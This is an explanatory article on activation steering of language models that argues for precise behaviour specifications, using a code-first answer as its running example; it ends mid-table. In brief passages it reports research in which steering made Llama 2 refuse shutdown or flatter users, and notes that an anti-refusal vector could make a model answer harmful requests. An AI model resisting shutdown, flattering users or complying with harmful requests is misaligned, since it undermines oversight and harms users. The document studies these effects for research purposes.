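# Specifying a Behaviour Precisely Enough to Steer a Language Model

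## What a steering vector is and what the specification is for

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it or changing its prompt. Someone collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that lack it, runs both through the model, computes how the model's internal numbers differ between them, and adds that difference to those numbers while the model answers new questions. Researchers have steered models towards truthfulness, refusal, flattery, anger and the use of emojis. Whoever steers the model first has to decide which behaviour they want. A behaviour specification states in writing when the behaviour should occur, what counts as showing it, what it replaces and what must not change.

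As a running example, when a user asks how to do something in code, the model should first give code that runs as written and does what the user asked, with at most 60 words of prose outside the code. Many models explain first and give the code later, if at all. The 60-word limit is illustrative, and another team might pick 30 or 100.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I like weddings" is three tokens in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

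The model computes the probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list number by number, and the model computes its prediction from the final list. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, it has 1,600 numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, an activation is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and another list of the same length can represent a direction in that space. A steering vector is a direction that we add to activations while the model generates text, to make a behaviour more or less likely.

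Each layer works from the output of earlier layers, so changing the activations at a middle layer affects the prediction. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a fictional model in which each activation is a single number. For the prompt "I love dogs", the activation at layer 6 for the token "I" is 20. Adding a steering vector for weddings, with a value of 36, raises it to 56. The remaining layers use this new value, and the predicted words change.

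It is not obvious that steering should work, because in most programs, adding a number to an intermediate value in memory produces garbage. Turner and colleagues hypothesise that it works because models represent features of text as directions, and the direction for a given feature stays roughly the same across many inputs. Successful steering is evidence for this hypothesis, but only for the features and prompts that people have tried. If a behaviour has no such direction, improving the wording of its specification will not create one.

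### From examples to a vector

A steering vector is built from contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two texts meant to differ only in whether the target behaviour is present. In the coding example, both texts might begin with the question "How do I reverse a list in Python?" The positive text continues with two lines of working code and a short remark, while the negative text continues with a paragraph about what reversing a list involves. That paragraph shows the counterpart behaviour, which is what the model does instead of the target behaviour.

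Someone runs both texts through the model and records an activation from each at the same layer. (Where in the text to record it is a decision for the stage of building the pairs.) Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives the difference for that pair, and the steering vector is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (positive activation − negative activation)

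Suppose each activation had only two coordinates and three pairs gave the differences (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1). The first coordinates average to 2 and the second to 0, so v = (2, 0). Suppose also that the first coordinate tracks whether the answer opens with code and the second tracks formality. One positive answer happened to be more formal than its partner and another less formal, so those differences cancelled. All three pairs differed in the same direction on opening with code, so that difference remained in the average.

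Averaging also preserves confounds, which are consistent differences between the two sides other than the target. If every positive answer had also been one unit more formal than its partner, the average would have been (2, 1), and steering with it would push the model towards formality as well as code. Adding more pairs of the same sort would not remove the confound, because none of them would differ in the opposite direction and cancel it out.

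Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that if one vector is added to every negative activation, the average difference brings the activations closest to their positive partners, as measured by mean squared distance. If d is the difference in a pair and v is the added vector, the mean squared distance is the average of ‖d − v‖². It is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when the average of d − v is zero, so v must equal the average of d. In the toy case, the squared distances from the pair differences to their average, (2, 0), add up to 4. The squared distances to (1, 1), which is one of the pair differences, add up to 10.

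This guarantee is narrow. The vector is optimal for moving activations on the supplied pairs, and moving activations is only a means to changing what the model writes. As Im and Li note, the quality of the pairs limits the result, and a vector that is best on average can still do badly on a particular prompt.

In their experiments, the difference of means beat every other method they tried on multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, using a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the steered model gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 86%, against 79% when the vector came from a classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones. The advantage was less consistent in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which steered three small models towards 150 target concepts.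 A classifier's vector did slightly better than the difference of means on two of the models and much worse on the third. Both methods learn from the same positive and negative texts, so a bad set of texts would make either vector worse.

Using the vector takes one addition. At a chosen layer, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number that the user sets. If h is (1, 4), v is (2, 0) and α is 2, then h′ is (5, 4). A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. The user normally repeats the addition for every token that the model generates.

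α needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the behaviour does not appear in the answer (under-steering), and if it is too large, the model stops addressing the prompt coherently (over-steering). For instance, a model steered towards emojis may print nothing else. In all three models that Fan and colleagues tested, under-steering became rarer and over-steering more common as α increased, while the success rate rose and then fell. The usable range of α varied widely between concepts.

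### From one pair to hundreds

In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, a version of the method that needed a single pair of prompts. Their best-known vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". Adding it changed GPT-2-XL's continuation of "I hate you because" from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

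Examples like this show that steering is possible, but they are weak evidence of how reliable it is. The researchers tried various pairs until they found ones that worked, and for their table of examples they chose the most striking of three completions. When they subtracted a blank prompt instead of "Hate", the "Love" vector had no useful effect, and the model went on insulting the reader. Only the subtracted prompt had changed, so what the target behaviour replaces needs as much thought in a specification as the target itself.

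Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, expecting that averaging over many varied pairs would reduce noise. They used 1,000 pairs for one of these behaviours, sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. They then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

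When told that people should eat only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and politely objected with it subtracted. The average results were more mixed. With the 13-billion-parameter model and no special instructions, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Using hundreds of pairs for a clearly named behaviour therefore did not guarantee a vector that worked on this test.

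The models in both papers are far behind current ones, but researchers still use the same arithmetic. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes the mean difference of paired activations as the dominant way to obtain a vector. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a difference of averages on models of up to 70 billion parameters to find the direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the other roles it can play.

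### The two jobs of a specification

The formula for v takes two sets of texts and returns the difference between them, without referring to any behaviour. The result is a vector for working code only because somebody sorted the texts by some idea of what working code is. The specification puts that idea into words and determines which texts go into the pairs. A judge (a person or another model) must later use the same specification to decide whether a steered answer shows the behaviour, and so whether the steering succeeded.

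In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a phrase such as "response with emojis" determined which 50 texts were positive and which 50 were negative, and then appeared in the instructions to the judging model. *PERSONA* (2026) automates this process by giving a language model the description of a personality trait and having it generate the test questions, the scoring rubric and the contrasting instructions that produce the pairs.

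A judge is often used before the vector exists, to select or sort the responses it is computed from. *Persona Matters* (2026) included a response in its pairs only if a judging model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait and at least 50 for coherence. Lu and colleagues had a judge separate responses that fully played a role from those that played it somewhat, still admitting to being an AI. They averaged each group separately, so a role such as "robot" could have two vectors. A different line between "fully" and "somewhat" would have put different responses into each average.

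An error in the specification therefore affects both the vector and the test. If the coding specification asked only for "an example", whoever writes the pairs might fill the positive side with fragments that use undefined variables and crash when run. The vector would then steer the model towards such fragments, and a judge using the same specification would accept them. The model would score very well even though its code failed for every user who tried it. Further testing against that specification would not reveal the problem.

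A different problem arises when the vector and the judging instructions rest on different readings of the same name. Panickssery and colleagues call one of their seven behaviours "Survival Instinct". Their judge, GPT-4, was told to give 10 points to an answer that accepts shutdown and 0 to one that resists it. Adding the vector made Llama 2 say that it would not resist being unplugged, and subtracting it produced a refusal. The vector matches the judging instructions, so the scores are sound, but a reader who went by the name would expect the opposite. Another team that used the vector but wrote its own judging instructions from the name would conclude that the vector backfires.

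The wording can matter even when the specification doesn't reverse the behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) measured how often a concept appeared in the output as α increased. Some curves dipped before rising again, where theory predicted a smooth climb. The researchers attributed this partly to the judge's instructions, so they wrote a more precise prompt with examples of related but distinct concepts that should not count.

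A specification written for steering can also guide a prompt or fine-tuning (further training on examples). Panickssery and colleagues tried both on the same seven behaviours.

### From a phrase to a specification

Two of the 150 concepts that Fan and colleagues used, "response provides a minimal working example" and "response uses example-first then explanation", are close to the coding example. Short phrases are reasonable for a study of that many concepts, but they leave a lot unspecified. The researchers tested every concept on the same 50 general prompts. One of these asks for a summary of a scientific abstract, and it is hard to say what a minimal working example of a summary would be. The coding example limits its scope, the set of prompts on which the behaviour is wanted, to questions about how to do something in code. It also requires that the code run, which a judge can check by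 running it.

Several steps remain between that sentence and a steered model. Someone has to write the specification out in full, and then two readers have to apply it independently to the same answers to see whether they agree. The next step is to check that a vector can produce the behaviour at all, since many precisely worded behaviours are hard to produce by steering. It is worth building the contrast pairs, computing the vector and measuring its effect on held-out prompts (ones not used to build or tune it) only after these checks. Faulty wording is easy to fix before the pairs are written, but fixing it afterwards means rewriting several hundred of them.

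The first step is to choose which behaviour to target. Turner and colleagues hoped that later methods might provide something like a "Be helpful" vector, and most people would ask for helpfulness first.

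## Why "more helpful" fails as a target

Suppose a team wants working code but asks for a vector that makes its model "more helpful". This target fails for four reasons. People mean different things by "helpful", so they disagree about which answers belong on the positive side of the pairs. What makes the positive answer better also varies from pair to pair, so the average mixes several directions. A chat model is already helpful, so the negative answers have to be refusals or bad ones, and the vector ends up separating answering from refusing. Finally, almost any change in the answers can be counted as more helpful, so no result would show that the steering had failed.

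Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Having a single author write every pair would avoid disagreement, but that author might still improve one answer by adding code and the next by adding reassurance.

### What people reward when they rate helpfulness

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of answers, so there is good evidence on how people apply the word "helpful". *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of ratings that the chip company NVIDIA released for training chat models. About 1,000 people scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At first they agreed only moderately about helpfulness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. On this measure of agreement between two judges, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

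The researchers and the firm that managed the raters then clarified the guidelines, including how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. They also kept only the three closest of up to five ratings for each answer, and removed the ratings of people who often disagreed with everyone else. Kappa rose to 0.71, then to 0.79 after they dropped the answers on which the remaining raters still differed by more than two points. They discarded about half of all ratings in total, so it is hard to tell how much of the final figure is due to clearer guidelines and how much to the removal of disagreement.

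*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the individual ratings, including those on answers that the published set leaves out. It also studies the MultiPref collection, in which four people compared each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters favoured different answers in 24% of the NVIDIA pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

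Careless rating accounts for little of this disagreement. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for each. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the NVIDIA cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, format in 32% and 20%, and an ambiguous prompt in 22% and 20%. One user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another had written "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the virtues of such a server and the other displayed a command prompt ready for input, and both are defensible readings of the request.

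The coding example also concerns length, format and level of detail. A programmer in a hurry and a student learning the language could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without either being wrong.

More recent ratings show much higher agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 overall and 0.90 for coding prompts, although they too kept the three closest ratings and dropped cases of large disagreement. For the coding prompts, they recruited people with software engineering experience and asked them to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Those instructions are a partial specification. They also favour commented code, which our coding example neither requires nor forbids, so a team that relied on these ratings would adopt a preference it had never discussed.

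In the NVIDIA ratings from 2024, helpfulness had a linear correlation of 0.94 with correctness, but only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with the number of characters. These figures don't support the common suspicion that helpfulness ratings mainly reward long answers. Verbosity mattered somewhat more in the first set of this series, *HelpSteer* (2023), where its correlation with helpfulness was 0.26.

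Raters can care about length even when the correlation is near zero. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, their preferences cancel in the average. This probably happens to some extent, since verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. It is also unclear whether the correlations hold for code, because Wang and colleagues excluded prompts containing code, saying their raters lacked the expertise to judge them.

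### How the average mixes several directions

The figures in this example are illustrative. A team collects 100 pairs under the label "more helpful". In 40 of them the positive answer is longer, in 25 it contains code and its partner does not, in 20 it is warmer, and in 15 it hedges more, admitting what it doesn't know. Assume that each difference is an arrow of length 1, that the four directions are orthogonal (at right angles to one another) and that there is no noise. The steering vector is then

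v = 0.40 length + 0.25 code + 0.20 warmth + 0.15 hedging

where "length" stands for the direction towards longer answers. The norm of v, which is how long the arrow itself is, comes to

‖v‖ = √(0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15²) = √0.285 ≈ 0.53

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction, regardless of their norms:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposed. The cosine between v and the length direction is 0.40/0.53, or 0.75. The cosine is 0.47 for code, 0.37 for warmth and 0.28 for hedging. A team that had hoped for code would get a vector that mainly makes answers longer.

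Raising the steering strength α doesn't help, because it scales all four components together. A pure code vector adds one unit of code at α = 1, while the mixed vector adds that much only at α = 4, along with 1.6 units of length, 0.8 of warmth and 0.6 of hedging. The usable range of α is limited, and much of the mixed vector's effect within that range consists of changes nobody asked for.

Now suppose a specification had told the team to include code only in the positive example of each pair, and the team did so in 90 pairs, while the other 10 differed only in length. The resulting vector would have a cosine of 0.99 with the code direction. The pairs therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as most of them differ in the same way.

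Disagreement between raters can also change the vector's direction. Suppose that in the original set the positive answer was longer in 25 of the 40 length pairs and shorter in the other 15. The length component would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and the vector would point more towards code.

| Illustrative set of 100 pairs | Norm of v | Cosine with length | Cosine with code | Length added per unit of code |
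|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 length, 25 code, 20 warmth, 15 hedging | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| The same, with the length pairs split 25 to 15 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| 90 code, 10 length | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

This team would be lucky that its raters split over length. If they had split over code instead, with 13 pairs favouring code and 12 favouring an explanation, the code component would have been 0.01 and steering would have had almost no effect on code. So two teams that both aim at "more helpful" could end up with quite different vectors.

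Real activations are messier than this because the direction for code is unlikely to be orthogonal to the direction for length, and each pair also differs in ways specific to its question. This raises the question of whether disagreement among the pairs matters in an actual model.

### Agreement among the pairs and success in steering

Braun (2025) tested this on 36 behaviours in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen. Each behaviour had a dataset of 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, a question in the short-sightedness dataset offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars is the matching answer. For each behaviour, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs, using activations at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama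 2 chat model, and tested it on 500 other questions.

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Braun measured how much steering raised the matching answer's logit relative to the other answer's, and counted the questions on which steering moved this difference in the wrong direction. He also ranked the behaviours by how steeply the average difference rose as the steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5.

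To measure agreement, he took the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, then averaged it over the pairs. Behaviours with higher agreement ranked higher, showed larger effects and had fewer questions on which steering backfired. All three relationships were statistically significant by Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the behaviours on two measures. Across all behaviours, steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

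The norms suggest the same cause. Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, so their average is much shorter than a typical difference. The individual differences had on average about twice the norm of the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times its norm for the least steerable. Since the norms varied little within each dataset, these ratios correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 and 0.25 between the differences and the steering vector.

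The mixed vector in our illustration would have a ratio of 1.9, about as good as Braun's best behaviours, but only because the illustration leaves out noise. A team can use the ratio to compare two targets on the same model, with the same layer and format of pairs, but it can't treat a ratio of 2 as a pass mark.

The direction of the differences seems to matter more than their size. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) looked at 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating positive and negative activations and how well steering worked. Braun found that separation predicted success, but he measured it as the distance between the two groups divided by the spread within them. A large distance helps little if the activations are so scattered that the groups overlap.

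Close agreement between the differences can also be misleading. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven prompt formats, some of which began with an instruction to show the behaviour or avoid it. The differences agreed much more closely when the prompts included such an instruction, and for most behaviours as few as 10 pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set. Yet no format produced vectors that clearly steered better than the others. This is probably because repeating an instruction creates a consistent difference between the two sides of each pair, whether or not that difference controls the answer. A team that puts "be helpful" in front of every positive text might therefore see close agreement and still have a poor vector.

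*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, suggests two explanations for low agreement. The model may not represent the behaviour as a single direction, or the chosen pairs may fail to bring that direction out. A better specification can help only with the second problem. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt format tended to be hard to steer with the others too, which suggests that rewriting the prompts often isn't enough.

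This evidence comes from one model released in 2023 and from questions with two fixed answers. It also compares different behaviours that each already had a name and a matching answer for every question, so it doesn't show that vague wording causes the disagreement. No steering experiment seems to have varied only the vagueness of the target, with the same model, prompts and number of pairs. The claim that "more helpful" produces a badly mixed vector is therefore based on the arithmetic, the evidence that people disagree about the word, and Braun's correlations between behaviours.

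### What goes on the negative side

To build a vector for "more helpful", we need less helpful texts to pair with the helpful ones. If we ask a modern chat model how to reverse a list in Python, it will help, because its developers trained it to. So we have to get the unhelpful answers some other way, and the easiest to get are refusals and wrong answers.

If the negative texts are refusals, the vector mostly captures the difference between answering and refusing. Earlier research found that models represent refusal as a fairly clean direction, so the pairs may agree well and the vector may steer the model away from refusing. But the model wasn't going to refuse the question about the list, and there is no reason to expect that pushing it further from refusal would make it put the code first. It would probably also make the model more likely to answer harmful requests, which the team did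 not want.

The NVIDIA raters' helpfulness scores closely followed correctness, so a team that paired highly rated answers with poorly rated ones would largely be pairing right answers with wrong ones. The resulting vector might help where the model knows the right answer but tends to give another. It would have little effect on whether an answer opens with code or with an explanation, since both can be correct.

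If asked to be only slightly less helpful, the model might answer briefly, answer vaguely or leave something out, depending on the question. That brings back the mixing problem on the negative side.

The shortage of contrast is likely to get worse as models improve. In the 2024 ratings, for example, answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, and coherence predicted helpfulness less well than in the 2023 set. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models, most of whose answers are coherent.

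Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, faced a similar shortage when they needed pairs of answers that differed in traits such as a stated desire for power. They took the answers from a model only partly trained to be helpful, because longer training makes a model's answers more alike. Answers from a 6.4-billion-parameter model also gave better results than those from a 175-billion-parameter one, possibly because they were more varied.

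The coding example avoids the shortage because both answers in each pair are good, and any competent model can write either. We couldn't use the word "helpful" to decide which answer belongs on the positive side.

### What would count as failure

If the team adds its "more helpful" vector and the answers get longer, it can call them more thorough. If they get shorter, it can call them more to the point, and if they contain more warnings, it can call them more responsible. The team can describe any outcome as an improvement, and after spending a month on the vector, it will be inclined to do so.

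The coding specification doesn't allow this. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that before steering, 30 of 100 answers opened with working code and stayed within 60 words of prose, and that after steering, 28 did. The vector has failed, even if the answers are pleasant to read.

A team can test even a target as broad as "more helpful" by asking judges whether the steered or the unsteered answer is more helpful. If they prefer the steered answer no more than half the time, the steering has failed. The claim that no result could count as failure is therefore too strong for any team that commits to this test in advance.

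But the test's outcome depends on who the judges are, because so many disagreements come down to taste. Using a model as the judge hides this dependence. Zhang and colleagues found that judging models consistently pick a winner even when people are divided. In some of the cases in the study, the judging model marked an answer down for asking what an ambiguous prompt meant.

A win also doesn't show which change the judges liked. The mixed vector in our illustration adds 1.6 units of length for every unit of code. If the judges like long answers, the steered model could win comfortably with hardly any more code than before. To rule this out, the team would have to tell the judges what to reward and what to ignore, which means writing a specification.

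### The case for broad words

The best argument for a broad target is that the model may already represent the concept as a single direction. One word could then pick out that direction, which would include parts of the concept that someone writing a detailed specification would have forgotten.

Some evidence for this comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that uses written principles in place of human ratings. One model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and a second, called a preference model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. Developers can then train a chat model to write answers that score well. Kundu and colleagues wrote four specific principles for each of five unwanted traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They also wrote general principles that all amounted to doing what is best for humanity.

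One comparison used the same questions and answers with both sets of principles, so only the principles differed. With a 175-billion-parameter model, the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some of the nine tests for these traits. They did worse on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, favouring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate set of 500 comparisons about general harmlessness, the general principles did better than the specific ones.

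Of the published experiments, this one seems to come closest to varying only the vagueness of the target. The detailed principles missed harms that the general ones caught, which is evidence that more detail is not always better. But the experiment tested preference models, not steering vectors, and the two sets of principles differed in content as well as detail. The general principles also worked only at the largest model size, so the approach depends on the model already having learned the concept well.

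*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model left to interpret a phrase such as "good for humanity" fills in the meaning from its training data. This may favour the views that are common there, in a way that is hard to detect before people start using the model. The same would apply to "helpful". If the training data mostly treats a helpful answer as a patient explanation, the word would steer the model away from the behaviour in the coding example.

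A more direct case is a steering method that starts with two words, "honest" and "dishonest". Its developer put them into short templates, such as "You are honest. What is the capital of France?", and recorded the activations just before the model answered, without writing or labelling any answers. The method then trains an adjustment to the model so that positive and negative steering strengths move the activations in opposite directions along the difference between the honest and dishonest recordings.

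The developer trained on 800 such pairs and tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas that did not resemble them. With a small model of about 1 billion parameters, steering changed the answer in the intended direction on about 30% of the questions that involved honesty, and in the wrong direction on about 2%. Instructing the model to be honest or dishonest changed the answer in the intended direction on 10%. These are the developer's own results, for one concept and mostly for small models, but they suggest that a broad word can be enough to find a usable direction.

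The results are less encouraging for the method described so far. An ordinary vector made by averaging the differences changed no answers in the same test. This fits Braun's finding about repeated instructions, since inserting the same two words into every pair may produce a very consistent difference that has little effect when we add it back.

After finding a direction, the developer also had to define success. Other people had annotated the dilemmas with the values that supported or opposed each action, and the developer used these annotations to decide which answers should change. Choosing a measure took several attempts. At first the developer tracked changes in the probability of each answer, but that score could improve when the model became more certain of the "no" it was already going to give. The developer then counted only answers that flipped, with penalties for flips the wrong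 way and flips on unrelated questions.

Kundu and colleagues also tested their result against something more precise than their general principles. They used questions about each trait, with one answer labelled harmless and one labelled risky. Both projects used a broad phrase to guide the search, but someone still had to define in detail what counted as success.

Honesty is also an easier case than helpfulness, because for many questions everyone can tell the honest answer from the dishonest one, whereas the more helpful answer depends on who is asking and why. If a model did represent helpfulness as a single direction, a vector along it could be useful, but the team would still have to check whether the steered model wrote code that runs.

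"More helpful" can still serve as a starting point. A team could build a rough vector from it, read how the steered answers differ and decide which changes it likes. If the team likes that answers now open with code that runs, it has found a behaviour it can write down.

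## Writing the specification

A team that wants its model to answer with code starts by writing one sentence about what the behaviour is for. The team then collects about thirty real answers, marks the ones it wants and works out what separates them from the others. It uses these notes to write the six parts of the specification: scope, observable act, threshold, counterpart behaviour, what must stay the same, and rulings on borderline cases.

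### What the behaviour is for

In the coding example, the purpose sentence is "A programmer with a task to do can copy the code, run it safely and get the result, without reading an explanation first." It favours the programmer in a hurry over the student learning the language.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) shows how much people differ in what they want from an answer. The researchers asked experts and lay users to write criteria for a model's answers in nutrition and maths teaching, both before and after seeing the answers. In maths, lay users wrote an average of 2.0 criteria for including examples before seeing the answers, compared with 0.8 for experts, but both groups averaged 5.6 criteria about reasoning and justification. One teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so that the student would do it before seeing the next, while a lay user wanted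 the model to walk the student through the whole solution.

Working code is the programming equivalent of the whole solution. It suits someone who needs the task done, but not the teacher who wanted to stop at step one. The study was small, its participants were not judging answers about programming, and it recorded what people asked for, not what they learned, so it doesn't show whether examples or explanations serve programmers better. But it gives no reason to expect a single answer for all of them, so the team has to choose. A company building a programming tutor could reasonably make explanation the target and code the counterpart.

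### Marking thirty answers

The team takes thirty prompts of the kind its users send, gets one answer to each from the unsteered model, and marks every answer as wanted or unwanted, with a short reason for each rejection. Thirty is a rule of thumb. One person can read that many answers closely, and they usually include some awkward cases.

Listing the features of good answers isn't enough, because the rejected answers may have them too. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for building scoring rules from examples, says that the user has to find what answers with the same score have in common and what distinguishes them from answers with other scores. The rules must then cover every input, including unusual ones.

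Suppose the team marks 12 answers as wanted and 18 as unwanted. Nine of the wanted answers open with working code and add a little prose. The other three contain no code and answer questions that begin with "why". Of the unwanted answers, ten open with an explanation, five open with code that crashes or does the wrong thing, and three open with working code but are long.

The team sets the scope from the three answers without code, which show that it wants the behaviour on only some programming questions. The five answers with faulty code show that opening with code isn't enough. The word limit also comes from the marks. The longest prose in the nine wanted answers with code is 52 words, and the shortest in the three answers the team rejected for length is 85. Any limit between the two would fit the marks equally well, and the team picks 60.

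The exercise also shows how often the model already does what the team wants. Here it did so on 9 of the 27 questions that don't ask "why". Fan and colleagues left out every combination of prompt and concept where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, because a success there wouldn't be evidence that steering worked. If 25 of the 27 answers had opened with working code, the team could have stopped here. If none had, it would have needed to write some such answers by hand, or instruct the model to produce them, before it could compare the two groups.

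### The standard for operational definitions

Behaviour analysts, who study and try to change what people do, have long had to describe behaviour precisely enough to count it. They write an operational definition, which describes the behaviour in terms of events that an observer can see or measure. Project ACCESS's *Operational Definitions*, a 2022 fact sheet for teachers in Missouri, requires a definition to be objective, clear and complete. An objective definition refers only to what people can observe, and leaves out emotions, thoughts and intent. A clear one lets several observers agree on whether the behaviour occurred. A complete one covers the forms the behaviour takes, with examples and non-examples where needed. The aim is for anyone who takes over the count from the teacher to record the same numbers.

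Someone who has never met the client should be able to measure the behaviour after reading its definition. Penn State World Campus' lesson *What Is Behavior?* gives a definition of spitting that meets this standard. It counts any time a person projects matter or objects from the mouth, but excludes drooling and saliva that escapes during a meal. The lesson rejects a definition of depression as any time a person "looks upset", presumably because each observer would have to decide what upset looks like.

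The idea is at least as old as a 1968 paper by Baer and colleagues. According to Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis*, they asked whether a trained reader could repeat a procedure from its description alone and get the same results. A full description also covers what else is likely to happen. For instance, a researcher who tells parents to ignore a child's whining should also tell them what to do if the child then gets upset.

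The three requirements vary slightly between studies. *The nature and structure of maternal parenting practices and infant behaviors*, a study of 923 mothers and their babies in nine countries, used "objective" and "clear" but replaced completeness with the requirement that observers need little or no inference. The researchers first wrote ordinary descriptions of what mothers and babies did at home, tested and refined them in the field, and then wrote formal definitions. They counted an activity only if it lasted at least 0.3 seconds, and they did not count a new instance after an interruption of less than a second.

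Four of the six parts of a behaviour specification follow from this standard. The observable act makes the specification objective, the threshold makes it clear, and the scope and rulings make it complete. The other two parts are there because of how steering works.

Project ACCESS tells teachers to leave replacement behaviours (what the child should do instead) out of the definition. The teacher is only counting at that stage, and ideas about what would help could influence what they record. A steering specification can't leave out the alternative because, as the "Love" vector showed, changing only the negative side can make a vector useless. It also has to list what must stay the same, since a vector can produce exactly the behaviour the team wanted and also change the tone or accuracy of the answer.

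According to the fact sheet, teachers shouldn't write "two to three times per week" into a definition, because a single incident in a week would then not count. For the same reason, "80% of answers open with code" doesn't belong in a behaviour specification. The threshold in a specification is for deciding whether a single answer shows the behaviour, and the final test is the place to set a goal for how often the steered model should show it.

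### Four drafts

The team's first draft is "more helpful with code". The previous section covered the problem with "helpful", but "with code" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the answer should contain code, or that the model should do better on any question about code, perhaps by explaining it more patiently.

*Developing a low back pain guideline implementation programme* describes a useful check for a draft specification. Physiotherapists and chiropractors had to describe a target behaviour so concretely that anyone watching a video of it would know at once that it was happening. The equivalent for a language model is to show a stranger an answer and ask them to point to the behaviour. "More helpful with code" fails this check because no one can point to the part of an answer it describes.

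The second draft is "gives code examples". This describes an observable act, since a stranger can point to a code example. But the draft doesn't say which prompts it applies to, and "code questions" could mean any question that mentions programming, any prompt that contains code, or only requests for code. "Which database should I use for a small shop?" is about programming, but most people who ask it want advice. "Summarise what this function does" comes with code but calls for a prose answer. The team goes back to its marks and limits the scope to questions about how to do something in code. It also decides to count database queries and shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) as code, because its users often ask for them.

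The second draft also covers a two-line fragment at the end of a 500-word essay. The third draft, "gives working examples rather than explanations", is meant to rule this out, but "working" and "rather than" can each mean several things.

*Evaluation parameters for evidence-based practices for people with autism spectrum disorder* points out a similar weakness in forms for reviewing research, which used words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" without defining them. Reviewers then have to fall back on their own definitions. "Working" has at least three. Code parses if the programming language's software can read it, it runs if it finishes without an error, and it does what was asked if the result is right. Here are four possible answers to "How do I reverse a list in Python?":

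| Code in the answer | Parses | Runs | Does what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print([3, 1, 2][::-1]` | no | no | no |
| `print(items[::-1])` | yes | no | no |
| `print(sorted([3, 1, 2]))` | yes | yes | no |
| `print([3, 1, 2][::-1])` | yes | yes | yes |

The first line lacks a closing bracket. The second crashes because nothing defines `items`. The third prints the list in ascending order (1, 2, 3) instead of reversed (2, 1, 3). Only the fourth gives the programmer in the purpose sentence what they need, so the final text requires all three.

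"Rather than explanations" could mean that the answer contains no prose, that it contains less prose than before, or that the code comes first. These readings give different verdicts on ordinary answers. Suppose that the unsteered model writes about 200 words of prose and that all the code below works:

| Answer | No prose | Less prose | Code first | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
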